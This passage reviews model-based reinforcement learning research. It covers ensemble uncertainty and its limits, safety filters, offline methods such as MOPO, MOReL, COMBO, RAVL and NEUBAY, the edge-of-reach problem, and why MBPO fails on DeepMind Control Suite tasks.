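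UPSi, a filter by Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, explicitly checks whether the robot could stay safe after the planning horizon ends. Before each real action, it searches for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. For each step, it calculates a region that should contain every state the robot could reach, and requires that region to lie inside both the safety limits and the model's trusted region. The last region must also lie inside a *terminal set* of states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For Walker, these might be states near a stable stance.

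The guarantee requires a suitable initial controller, smooth dynamics and a model that is unbiased wherever it is certain. In their experiments, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues used a simplified version inside MBPO. It made exploration much safer than earlier filters based on neural networks did, and its policies performed about as well as ordinary MBPO's.

### Does disagreement track error?

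All these methods assume that the model is accurate wherever its networks agree. The most direct support comes from small systems where researchers can compare the networks' disagreement to the model's actual error. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues trained an ensemble on pendulum data and mapped the two over the whole state space. Both were low near the training data and grew with distance from it.

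Eisele and colleagues made a stricter check on the cart. They took the first five models from one training run and compared them with the simulator on two grids of 81 by 81 states, with 32 actions in each state. Every state and action in the trusted region had a one-step error below 0.01. The region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the trusted region, so the estimate was cautious. But the check covered only two slices of the cart's state, which has just four numbers and changes smoothly. The result doesn't show that disagreement works as well when a foot strikes the ground.

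Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the networks are likely to make the same mistake. If none of the recorded landings involved a slip, all five networks may predict that the foot will grip on the next, harder landing. They have the same architecture and nearly the same data, so they may well extrapolate in the same way. Policy training makes this more dangerous, because a policy that can't exploit errors outside the trusted region can still learn to exploit the shared errors inside it.

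Disagreement between networks can also miss errors when the model is too simple for its environment, and more data will not fix this. Abbas and colleagues call this problem *model inadequacy*. They fitted networks to 5,000 points on the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. Large networks fitted it well, and their disagreement rose outside the range of the data, as it should. Small networks could not follow the curve, but their disagreement did not show where within that range they were wrong, because with plenty of data they had converged on similar wrong answers.

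Abbas and colleagues tested value expansion with models of different sizes on Acrobot, a control task with a two-link pendulum. Models with 4 or 16 hidden units severely damaged learning when the agent relied on them everywhere. Giving less weight to targets where an ensemble of models disagreed more helped early in training, but with the 4-unit model, performance consistently collapsed later. As training continued, the disagreement became less and less correlated with the true error.

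Weighting by the networks' own predicted variance worked much better. With this weighting, even the model with 4 hidden units helped the agent learn faster than it did without a model. Acrobot has no randomness, so the variance must have represented the part of the dynamics that the network was too small to express, rather than noise in the environment. The sum of predicted variance and disagreement predicted error best throughout training.

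Four hidden units is an extreme case, and the MuJoCo models have hundreds in each of several layers, but the result still complicates the division into two kinds of uncertainty. Infoprop treats predicted variance as environment noise and passes it on to the simulated data. If the variance comes from a limited model instead, Infoprop would preserve the model's error as if it were randomness in the environment.

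An uncertainty estimate can also be too large or too small. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If it predicts a bell curve, for example, about 68% of outcomes should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the mean. If only 40% do on held-out transitions, the agent can widen the predicted spread until about 68% do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include calibrated model-based reinforcement learning among the representative work on faulty predictions in *Towards Safe World Models*, and warn that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

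MACURA and Infoprop are partly protected from poor calibration because they set their limits from the model's own uncertainty on or near real data. If MACURA's disagreement values were all half as large, its threshold would halve too. But both methods still depend on uncertainty rising when the error does. This is hard to check with held-out data, because the next policy may visit states unlike any in that data.

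### Could one network be enough?

An ensemble of seven networks takes roughly seven times as much computation to train as one. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *When to Trust Your Data* (2024) that Zheng and colleagues (2022) matched MBPO's performance with a single model by adding a regularisation term to the critic's training. The term makes the critic smoother, so it gives similar values to similar states, and a small error in a predicted state does less harm. This suggests that much of the ensemble's benefit in MBPO may have come from limiting the effect of model errors on the critic. It doesn't show that this method can replace an ensemble for detecting unreliable predictions, because MBPO never used its ensemble for that.

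Li and colleagues train one network instead of an ensemble and discard every simulated transition whose state and action are too far from all those in the real buffer. The permitted distance grows during training as the model improves. Their theory assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly, because otherwise a transition close to real data could have a very different outcome. On MuJoCo tasks, MBPO with this filter and no ensemble performed better than the original MBPO, using fewer real steps.

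Unlike MACURA, the filter can remove a transition from the middle of a rollout and keep later ones that return to familiar states. This is reasonable for an off-policy agent, because a transition can be accurate even if an earlier model error led the rollout to the state where that transition starts.

Distance from the recorded data can flag a state where the networks agree but are wrong, because it doesn't depend on their predictions. However, this measure treats a given distance as equally risky everywhere. A posture 2 millimetres from a recorded one is safe to simulate in mid-air but may not be at the moment of landing, where the networks in an ensemble might disagree.

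## What changes when no new real data can be collected?

In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot act in the environment until training is over. For the hopper, this would mean training on a million recorded steps without access to the robot. Hospitals and car makers have large records of past decisions, but they can't let an untrained policy experiment on patients or in traffic. Dreamer 4, which trains inside a video model, also learns from fixed data.

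An offline version of MBPO fits its dynamics model once and then repeats the rest of the loop, from branched rollouts to actor and critic updates. It collects no more real data, which makes the model's errors much more harmful.

### Errors that nothing corrects

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the hopper gains speed by leaning far forward. An online agent would try this, fall over and correct its model with the new data. An offline agent also learns to lean, but it never visits the states where the model is wrong, so the error stays. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) points out that errors in unfamiliar states often drive useful exploration online but can be harmful when no interaction is possible.

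Model-free agents have a similar problem with actions that the dataset doesn't contain. The critic may overestimate the values of these actions, and the agent can't try them to check. Sims, Lu and colleagues call this the *out-of-sample action problem* in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A dynamics model can partly solve it by predicting what the new actions would lead to.

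Yu, Thomas and colleagues checked whether this helps on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data from simulated robots. Its locomotion tasks are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, each with four datasets. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a half-trained one, and "mixed" data from everything an agent stored while training to medium skill. "Medium-expert" data combine medium and expert behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Ordinary MBPO outscored soft actor-critic on 11 of the 12 datasets, although neither method was designed for offline use. On HalfCheetah's mixed data, MBPO scored 47.3 and soft actor-critic scored −2.4.

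### Charging for uncertainty

MOPO is MBPO with a penalty on the reward. Its justification starts from an exact expression for how much the model overestimates a policy's return:

$$\hat\eta[\pi]-\eta[\pi] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho^{\pi}}\big[G(s,a)\big], \qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}[V^{\pi}(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V^{\pi}(s')].$$

Here V^π is the policy's true value function, and the first expectation is a discounted sum over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. At each simulated step, G measures how much better the predicted next state is than the real one. The agent can't compute G, since it knows neither p nor V^π. But suppose it has an error estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than the total variation distance between the true and predicted next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, G can't exceed u/(1 − γ), so the agent can subtract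 the worst case from every reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Every policy's return in the penalised model is now at most its true return. By maximising the penalised return, the agent raises a floor under its real performance. The policy π̂ that it ends up with satisfies

$$\eta[\hat\pi] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\big\{\eta[\pi]-2\lambda\,\varepsilon_u(\pi)\big\},$$

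where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along the policy's simulated trajectories. The agent should therefore do about as well as the policy that recorded the data, because the model is accurate where that policy goes. It may also leave the data behind when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

At γ = 0.99, λ is 99. If u is 0.001 at every step of the best policy's path, ε_u is 0.1 and the learned policy can fall short of the best one by at most 19.8, out of a possible return of 100. If u is 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.99 from each step's reward and the maximum shortfall is 198, which exceeds the possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing. In a deterministic simulator, u would have to be 1 almost everywhere. Yu, Thomas and colleagues mention the Wasserstein distance as an alternative, but using it requires assuming that the value function is smooth, which an offline agent generally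 can't verify.

The working algorithm is looser than the theory. It uses

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,\max_{i}\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F,$$

where the norm condenses the spread that network i predicts into one number, and the user sets λ by hand. This estimator, Yu, Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, "lacks theoretical guarantees". It also relies on each network's own predicted variance rather than on disagreement, although Chua and colleagues had warned that this variance can be arbitrary where a network has no data.

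The 2020 scores varied a great deal with the type of data:

| Data | Imitating the data | Best model-free method | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 10.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 6.6 | 81.3 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

MOPO did best on varied data. It did worse on the medium datasets, and Yu, Thomas and colleagues suspect that the actions there were too alike for the model to generalise. On Hopper's medium-expert data, copying the recorded actions beat every other method, and MOPO, despite its penalty, scored lower than MBPO, which has none. Some of these weaknesses came from the settings or the data, since a tuned MOPO later reached 84.1 on a newer version of the Walker2d medium data.

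The penalty was more clearly useful when the task changed. Yu, Thomas and colleagues took recordings of a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead and replaced the rewards with ones for running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO earned a return of 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 14 for MBPO. On a similar test, in which a running HalfCheetah had to learn to jump, MOPO earned 4,017 and MBPO 2,971.

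*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied this approach to real robots. It uses PPO and bases the penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

### Stopping at the border

*MOReL* (2020), which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published at about the same time, draws a hard line instead. The agent divides all state–action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is unknown if any two networks in the ensemble make predictions further apart than a threshold θ, and it leads straight to an extra state called HALT:

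$$\tilde p(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{if } \max_{i,j}\|\mu_i(s,a)-\mu_j(s,a)\| \le \theta,\\[2pt] \text{HALT, with certainty} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent can never leave HALT, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that its reward there is a fixed negative value. To do well in this altered model, a policy has to stay in known states.

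*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction with a reward of zero after the stop. Zero is a large enough penalty for the hopper because it earns about 1 or more for every step it stays upright. In a task that gives a negative reward for each step until the agent reaches a goal, a reward of zero forever would give the agent an incentive to trigger the stop, so the penalty has to suit the task.

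*Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) lists what MOReL's guarantee depends on. The recorded starting states must resemble the real ones, the model's largest error in the known region must be small, and the best policy must not leave that region too soon. The bound includes this last condition as the expected value of γ^T, where T is the step at which the best policy first leaves. At γ = 0.99, γ^T is 0.90 if that happens after 10 steps and 0.007 if it happens after 500. According to *MOReL*, no offline algorithm can improve on this bound in the worst case. The analysis is therefore tight, but that doesn't help an agent whose data omit the first steps of good behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for a variant that also has to learn the reward function.

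MOPO and MOReL treat a brief risk very differently. For example, the hopper might be able to switch to a faster gait that earns 4 per step instead of 3, but only by passing through one posture that the data barely cover. If MOPO subtracts a penalty of 5 for that posture, its agent still gains about 100 in discounted return from the faster gait, so it switches. MOReL's agent would go to HALT and lose all later reward, so it keeps the slower gait. Keeping the slower gait is better if the model is badly wrong about the posture, and worse otherwise.

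Both guarantees depend on the uncertainty estimate. If all the networks made the same mistake about leaning forward, for example, MOReL would classify the lean as known.

### Lowering simulated values

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, argue that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are too unreliable to build on, and that an offline agent can do without them. COMBO leaves the model and the rewards alone and changes how the critic learns:

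$$Q \leftarrow \arg\min_{Q}\; \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat\rho}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim d_f}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

The last term is the usual squared error against a bootstrapped target y, computed over a mixture d_f of real and simulated transitions. The terms before it push values down on pairs from the model's rollouts (ρ̂) and up on pairs from the dataset (𝒟).

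If the critic is a table, we can solve for each entry by setting the derivative to zero:

$$Q(s,a) = y - \beta\,\frac{\hat\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where d(s, a) is the pair's share of the dataset. Suppose a pair makes up 2% of the simulated data and never occurs in the real data, and the mixture is half and half. Its share of the mixture is 1%, so its value drops by 2β. A pair that is equally common in both keeps its ordinary value.

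If the weight β is large enough, the critic's estimate of a policy's return is a lower bound on the true return, apart from sampling error. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also prove that the learned policy improves safely on the policy that collected the data. Under certain conditions, their bound is tighter than the one for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a model-free method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions in recorded states.

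In COMBO's formula, the size of the reduction depends on how much more often a pair occurs in simulation than in the data, not on the model's error. The drawback is that COMBO lowers the value of an unrecorded state as much when the model's prediction is accurate as when it is badly wrong.

In 2021, COMBO had the highest score on 9 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. But on the newer datasets it averages 66.8, while a tuned MOPO averages 70.3. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal, COMBO scored 80.3 in the smallest maze and zero in all the larger ones.

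Researchers often choose settings like λ by running each candidate policy in the real environment, which an offline agent isn't supposed to need. Yu, Kumar and colleagues also addressed this problem in COMBO, setting β and the share of real data by an automatic rule that uses only the dataset and the model.

### States at the edge of reach

All three methods blame the model for the trouble with offline training. Sims and colleagues found another cause, which comes from cutting rollouts short.

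Picture a corridor of numbered cells. The data cover cells 1 to 3, the robot moves at most one cell per step, and each rollout lasts two steps. A rollout from cell 3 can reach cell 4 and then cell 5, where it ends:

| Cell | Earliest arrival | Simulated transition from here | Role in the critic's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | In the data | 3 → 4 | Training updates its value |
| 4 | First simulated step | 4 → 5 | Training updates its value |
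| 5 | Second and last simulated step | None | Its value serves as a target, but training never updates it |

Cell 5 is an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that policies can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no earlier. A rollout from cell 2 ends in cell 4, but this is harmless because rollouts from cell 3 pass through cell 4 and continue. For each transition, the critic updates the value of the first state using the value of the next state. Cell 5 is only ever the next state, so the critic never updates its value directly and relies on whatever the network extrapolates.

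If the estimated value of cell 5 is 50 too high, the error passes back along the rollout, shrinking only by the discount factor at each step. At γ = 0.99, it adds 49.5 to the value of cell 4 and about 49 to that of cell 3. A neural network's estimates for neighbouring states also tend to change together, so raising the estimate for cell 4 tends to raise the one for cell 5, which raises the next target for cell 4. Meanwhile, the actor learns to head for cell 5 because it has the highest estimated value.

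This resembles the false values in Aminmansour and colleagues' BorderWorld, where the agent assigned value to an impossible position inside a wall. Here, though, the state can be real and the model's prediction of it exactly right. An online agent would walk to cell 5 and record what happens next, but an offline agent can't.

### Training with the true dynamics

Sims and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself and changing nothing else. If model error were the only problem, scores should have gone up. They ran the comparison with MOBILE, a penalty method that was among the best at the time. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero, and MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all become the same unpenalised procedure.

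| Data | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, using the perfect model mostly gave disastrous results. The earlier explanation, that offline agents fail because they exploit errors in the model, can't account for this because this model had none.

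Without a penalty, the critic's values grew beyond 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, predicted rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to explain this. In the three datasets that Sims and colleagues checked, the learned models' predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. On Walker2d, predicted and true rewards both averaged 3.96.

Sims and colleagues isolated the cause with a small artificial task in which a point moves on a plane. Rollouts used the exact dynamics and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for places it had no data on, and finally ignored the reward. When the researchers supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

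Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier uncertainty penalties worked largely by accident. States far from the data tend to be both uncertain and at the edge of reach, so penalizing uncertainty also discourages the agent from going where the critic's values are wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the edge-of-reach problem itself. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the critics' disagreement was only 0.27 to 0.49. The simulator test shows that short rollouts can ruin training without any model error, but it doesn't show that model errors are harmless. They also note that models for these benchmarks are very accurate and that both problems may matter elsewhere.

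RAVL, their remedy, moves the caution from the model to the critic. It trains N critics, usually ten, towards the lowest of their estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,\dots,N} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

Like the networks in a dynamics ensemble, the critics differ most where they have only extrapolated. If ten critics estimate the value of cell 4 at about 100 but that of cell 5 at anywhere from 60 to 180, the target uses the lowest estimate, 60, so training doesn't push the agent toward cell 5. RAVL doesn't require an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and it worked with both the learned and the true dynamics.

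### Learning for many possible worlds

The other way to deal with the edge of reach is to move it further away by using longer rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, by Ni, Derman and colleagues, does this with an agent called NEUBAY. Repeated updates along an H-step rollout pass an error ε in the last state's value back to the first state as γ^H ε. At γ = 0.99, 95% of the error survives a 5-step rollout, 53% survives 64 steps and 0.6% survives 512. In a long rollout, most of the value estimate comes from predicted rewards, which are accurate only if the model is accurate.

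NEUBAY also rejects the idea that an offline agent must be pessimistic. A fixed dataset is compatible with many different environments. Pessimistic methods in effect prepare for the worst of these, whereas NEUBAY maximises the average return:

$$\text{pessimistic: } \max_{\pi}\,\min_{m}\, J(\pi,m) \qquad\qquad \text{NEUBAY: } \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal D}}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

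J(π, m) is the policy's return in environment m, and ℙ_𝒟 is the *posterior*, a distribution that gives more weight to environments that fit the data better. NEUBAY approximates the posterior with 100 networks, each representing one possible environment.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines. The data contain 1,000 plays of machine A, which pays out half the time, and none of machine B. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays A. NEUBAY trains in worlds where B is better and worlds where it is worse, so it learns to try B for a while and keep playing it if it pays out more often than A. If ten tries are enough to tell, then over 100 plays this strategy wins on average 20 more times than always playing A when B pays out 70% of the time, and 2 fewer times when B pays out 30% of the time.

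An agent that behaves this way needs a memory, so NEUBAY's actor and critic are recurrent networks that take in the whole episode so far. NEUBAY also uses the same dynamics network for an entire rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. Any of the 100 networks could be used for the next rollout, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of a single one.

### Layer normalisation and the stopping rule

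Rollouts of hundreds of steps need a model whose predictions don't run away. NEUBAY's networks predict the change in state, and they apply *layer normalisation* to the signals inside the network:

$$\hat s' = s + W^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(\psi(s,a))\big).$$

ψ(s, a) is a list of k internal signals and W is the matrix of output weights. LN shifts and rescales the signals so that their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, which fixes their overall length at √k whatever the input was. ReLU can only shorten the list, so one step can't move the state by more than √k‖W‖. By the triangle inequality, H steps can't move it by more than

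$$\|\hat s_H - s_0\| \;\le\; H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|.$$

With 200 signals and ‖W‖ = 0.01, the limit is 0.14 per step and 14 after 100 steps. Predictions can therefore drift at most linearly, whereas an ordinary network's can grow exponentially. The bound limits the error only indirectly, since a prediction within it may still be wrong by as much as the combined size of the true and predicted states. But unlike Asadi and colleagues' cap on the weights, it limits how far the state can move without limiting how sharply the model reacts to a small change, such as a foot touching the ground.

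Ni and colleagues fed recorded actions to models with and without layer normalisation, in 18 combinations of training and test data. Without layer normalisation, the worst predictions exploded in 16 of the combinations, in one case after about 10 steps, but none exploded with it.

The stopping rule depends on how much the networks disagree, which Ni and colleagues measure as the standard deviation of their mean predictions, U(s, a). They compute U for every state and action in the dataset and use the ζ-quantile as the threshold. At ζ = 1, a rollout continues until the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data. At ζ = 0.9, it ends at any step that is more uncertain than 90% of the data. If each step had an independent one-in-ten chance of exceeding that threshold, even a simulation that resembled the data perfectly would stop after about 10 steps on average.

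When a rollout stops, the critic estimates the return from the last state onwards, as it would if the rollout had ended after a fixed number of steps. MOReL instead treats the stop as a failure.

### What the long rollouts achieved

In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length at ζ = 1 was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted 256 to 1,000 steps. For the hopper, 512 steps is about four seconds.

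NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, against 83.6 for VIPO, the best of its rivals and a pessimistic method. Shorter rollouts were ruinous:

| When rollouts end | Average score |
|---|---|
| ζ = 1 | 80.1 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 |
| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 |
| After 256 steps | 70.6 |
| After 10 steps | 24.8 |
| After 3 steps | 14.8 |

Where training collapsed, the critic's values were far above the policy's actual returns, as expected from the edge-of-reach argument. The number of networks mattered less, but reducing it from 100 to 20 still lowered the average to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the average to 65.9.

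The results support the long rollouts better than they support the Bayesian argument. When Ni and colleagues removed the memory that the agent needs to work out which world it is in, the locomotion average fell only to 75.8. On a second locomotion benchmark, the agent without memory did slightly better. In AntMaze, however, removing memory cut the average on the four tasks that NEUBAY could partly solve from 43.2 to 1.3.

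AntMaze was also where NEUBAY did worst relative to other methods. It averaged 28.8 over six tasks, compared with 64.9 for the best model-based method, and rarely reached the goal in the largest mazes. The recordings follow narrow corridors, the robot's feet constantly make and break contact, and the only reward comes at the goal. More generally, NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with fairly varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow behaviour.

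A penalty still helps on some tasks. Adding one to NEUBAY raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper's random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a task where a robotic hand learns to turn a pen from human demonstrations. Each of these needed a penalty of a different size. Applying the same moderate penalty to every locomotion dataset left the average almost unchanged at 80.4, and a heavy one lowered it to 57.4. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the four-task average from 43.2 to 5.0.

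Ni and colleagues tuned the memory's learning rate and the share of real data for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the true environment. Most of the competing methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the scores are higher than someone with only a dataset should expect.

### Short rollouts or long ones?

Janner and colleagues found that 200-step rollouts made MBPO worse on Hopper, while NEUBAY fails without rollouts of about that length. An online agent such as MBPO keeps visiting the states where its rollouts end, so its critic estimates their values reasonably well and a long rollout mostly adds model error. This fits Palenicek and colleagues' finding that extra predicted rewards barely changed an online critic's targets. An offline agent such as NEUBAY can't collect new data to correct the critic's estimate at the end of a rollout, so a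 longer rollout can be worth a good deal of added model error because it gives that estimate less weight.

MBPO's model also differed from NEUBAY's in having only a handful of networks, no layer normalisation and no stopping rule. NEUBAY still averaged 70.6 when its rollouts had a fixed length of 256 steps, so the stopping rule accounts for only part of the improvement.

Short rollouts can also work offline. RAVL uses rollouts of one or five steps and averages about 77 on the same 12 datasets, because its critics are pessimistic about the states where rollouts end. MOReL can run rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe model error. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because a rollout that enters an unknown region ends in the HALT state, so it never uses the critic's estimate of the value beyond that point. MOPO does use that estimate, and its rollouts are usually one to five steps long.

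ADM-v2, an agent that other researchers developed at the same time as NEUBAY, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and combines them with an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues report that it benefited most from long rollouts when the penalty was strong. With a light penalty, very long rollouts could make it worse. An offline agent without a strong penalty therefore needs rollouts long enough to outweigh the critic's false values but short enough that the model's own errors don't dominate.

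## When does simulated data make learning worse?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MBPO on six OpenAI Gym tasks and fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks that uses the same physics engine as Gym. Simulated data helped on all six Gym tasks but often slowed learning on the Control Suite tasks, and on several of those the agent never did better than a random policy. By late 2024, around a thousand papers had cited MBPO, but only two had reported running it on the Control Suite.

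### Same physics engine, opposite results

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO and soft actor-critic six times each on every task. Without simulated transitions, their version of MBPO is soft actor-critic with the same settings, so the comparison should isolate the effect of simulated data, except possibly for the number of updates. According to the paper's text, soft actor-critic makes one update per real step and MBPO makes 20, but the paper's list of settings has 20 for both. If the text is right, MBPO's extra updates could account for some of the difference.

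MBPO learned more slowly than soft actor-critic on some Control Suite tasks, learned about as fast on others, and failed completely on six. In a later paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil count seven failures: *hopper-stand* and *hopper-hop*, three humanoid tasks (stand, walk and run), and two tasks with a four-legged robot (walk and run).

Compounding error can't explain these failures, because every rollout was one step long. The trouble was already there in the first step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured it as a percentage,

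$$\frac{\|\hat y-y\|}{\|y\|}\times 100,$$

where y is the true next observation and reward and ŷ is the prediction. On all six Gym tasks, the error settled well below 25%. On the tasks where MBPO failed, it settled above 25%, and on the two hopper tasks above 100%. A model that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%. The measurements used the replay buffer, which is the data the models had trained on, so unfamiliar states aren't to blame either.

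On *hopper-stand* and *humanoid-stand*, returns fell as the share of simulated data in each batch grew, and on *humanoid-stand* even a small share did severe damage. This is good evidence that the number of updates was not the main cause of the drop.

Tuning did not help. Besides the 93 configurations on *hopper-stand* described earlier, the researchers tried 81 more on each of the two tasks, for a total of 441 runs. The best run in the first sweep briefly reached a return of 93 and then collapsed, while soft actor-critic averages about 300 on *hopper-stand* after the same 50,000 steps.

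A second Dyna-style algorithm, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), failed on the same six tasks. Unlike MBPO, ALM has a deterministic actor, works with compressed states, and trains only the actor on simulated trajectories. A version of ALM without simulated data learned well.

In the Control Suite, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and episodes never end early, whereas in Gym, rewards have no fixed scale and a fall usually ends the episode. Gym's humanoid also has stiffer, more heavily damped joints, which make it steadier. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite an experiment by Voelcker and colleagues, who removed the early endings from Gym's Hopper and changed nothing else. MBPO then failed, but ALM still learned. Early endings therefore affect MBPO's performance, but they can't be the whole explanation, since MBPO did fairly well on the Control Suite's walker, which has none.

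### Would a perfect model have helped?

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced the learned model with the simulator on six Control Suite tasks. The agent improved on tasks where it had failed completely with the learned model, but on four of the six it still did not consistently learn faster than soft actor-critic. Holland and colleagues had found something similar on Atari, where one-step rollouts from a perfect model gave little benefit beyond that of extra updates on real data.

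Another possible cause was *loss of plasticity*, in which a network becomes worse at learning after long training on changing targets. The standard remedy is to reset the network's weights periodically and let it relearn from the buffer. Resetting the dynamics model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the actor and critic let MBPO overtake ordinary soft actor-critic on both quadruped tasks and make some progress on *humanoid-walk*, but it didn't help on the other tasks. Resets also work without a model, and soft actor-critic did better than MBPO when both used the same resets.

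The first paper thus ended with a long list of factors that explained the failures only partly or not at all. The most useful clue was the critic's value estimates. On several failing tasks, they fell to around −10⁸, although no Control Suite reward can be negative. On others, they settled near zero.

### How the rewards disappeared

An agent that never improves collects poor data, which makes its model worse, so it is hard to tell cause from effect when the agent and model are trained together. In their later paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore trained MBPO's model ensemble on good data from a competent policy. They trained soft actor-critic three times on *humanoid-stand*, chose the run with the most consistently high returns, and gradually fed its stored transitions to the ensemble, as though the agent were collecting them. They did the same with Gym's Walker2d, where MBPO works.

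On *humanoid-stand*, the model still predicted rewards close to zero, although the real rewards were much higher. The researchers trace the failure through these steps:

1. Each network predicts the change in state and the reward together and trains on one combined loss. MBPO rescales the network's inputs to a common range but leaves the outputs alone.
2. On this task, the state targets and the reward are on very different scales, so the state dominates the loss and the network barely learns the reward.
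3. The predicted rewards collapse towards zero. Simulated transitions make up 95% of each batch, so they swamp the few correct rewards.
4. The critic learns that nothing is worth much, and the actor gets no useful guidance. The agent keeps behaving almost at random, and the buffer fills with uninformative data.

Suppose one velocity changes by about 5 in a step and the reward is 0.5. If the network predicts a variance of 1 for both, a 20% error in the velocity adds 1 to the loss, but a 20% error in the reward adds only 0.01. In principle, the network can correct this imbalance by predicting a much smaller variance for the reward, which would magnify the reward's errors in the loss. Evidently it did not correct the imbalance well enough here.

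The effect on the critic can be just as large. If a humanoid earns 0.8 per step and γ is 0.99, the value of standing is 80. If 95% of transitions are simulated and have a reward of zero, the average reward in a batch is 0.04, and a critic that fits this average would converge to a value of 4.

Small errors in the reward alone can't produce a value of −10⁸, which would require a reward of −1 million at every step. The critic's errors must also have been feeding back into it through its bootstrapped targets. In the first paper, layer normalisation in the critic removed the most extreme values, but many critics' estimates then settled near zero, and the agent still did no better than soft actor-critic.

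The repair for the rewards is simple. Before each refit, the agent computes the mean and standard deviation of every output over the replay buffer, and trains the network on the rescaled values:

$$\tilde y_j = \frac{y_j-\operatorname{mean}(y_j)}{\operatorname{std}(y_j)}.$$

It then converts the predictions back to the original units. An error of one standard deviation now counts the same for the reward as for any velocity. With this change, the predicted rewards matched the real ones closely. In three full training runs on *humanoid-stand*, the critic's values rose as the agent explored. MBPO did better than a random policy there for the first time, but still worse than soft actor-critic.

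### Predicting changes or whole states

Even after rescaling, the ensemble's predicted variance was much higher on *humanoid-stand* than on Walker2d. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then trained the networks to predict the next state s′ directly, instead of the change from s to s′ as in MBPO. The predicted variance dropped sharply, and returns on *humanoid-stand* rose well beyond what rescaling alone had achieved.

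Predicting the next state s′ and predicting the change s′ − s give the same information, since the current state s is known. Which target is easier for a network of a given size to learn seems to depend on the system. Lambert and colleagues found neither consistently better, and NEUBAY's very long rollouts worked with predicted changes.

High variance in the model's predictions harms learning because the agent draws each simulated state from the predicted bell curve. If the predicted spread is wider than the effect of the robot's torques, good and bad actions lead to similar-looking outcomes, and the critic can't learn which are better.

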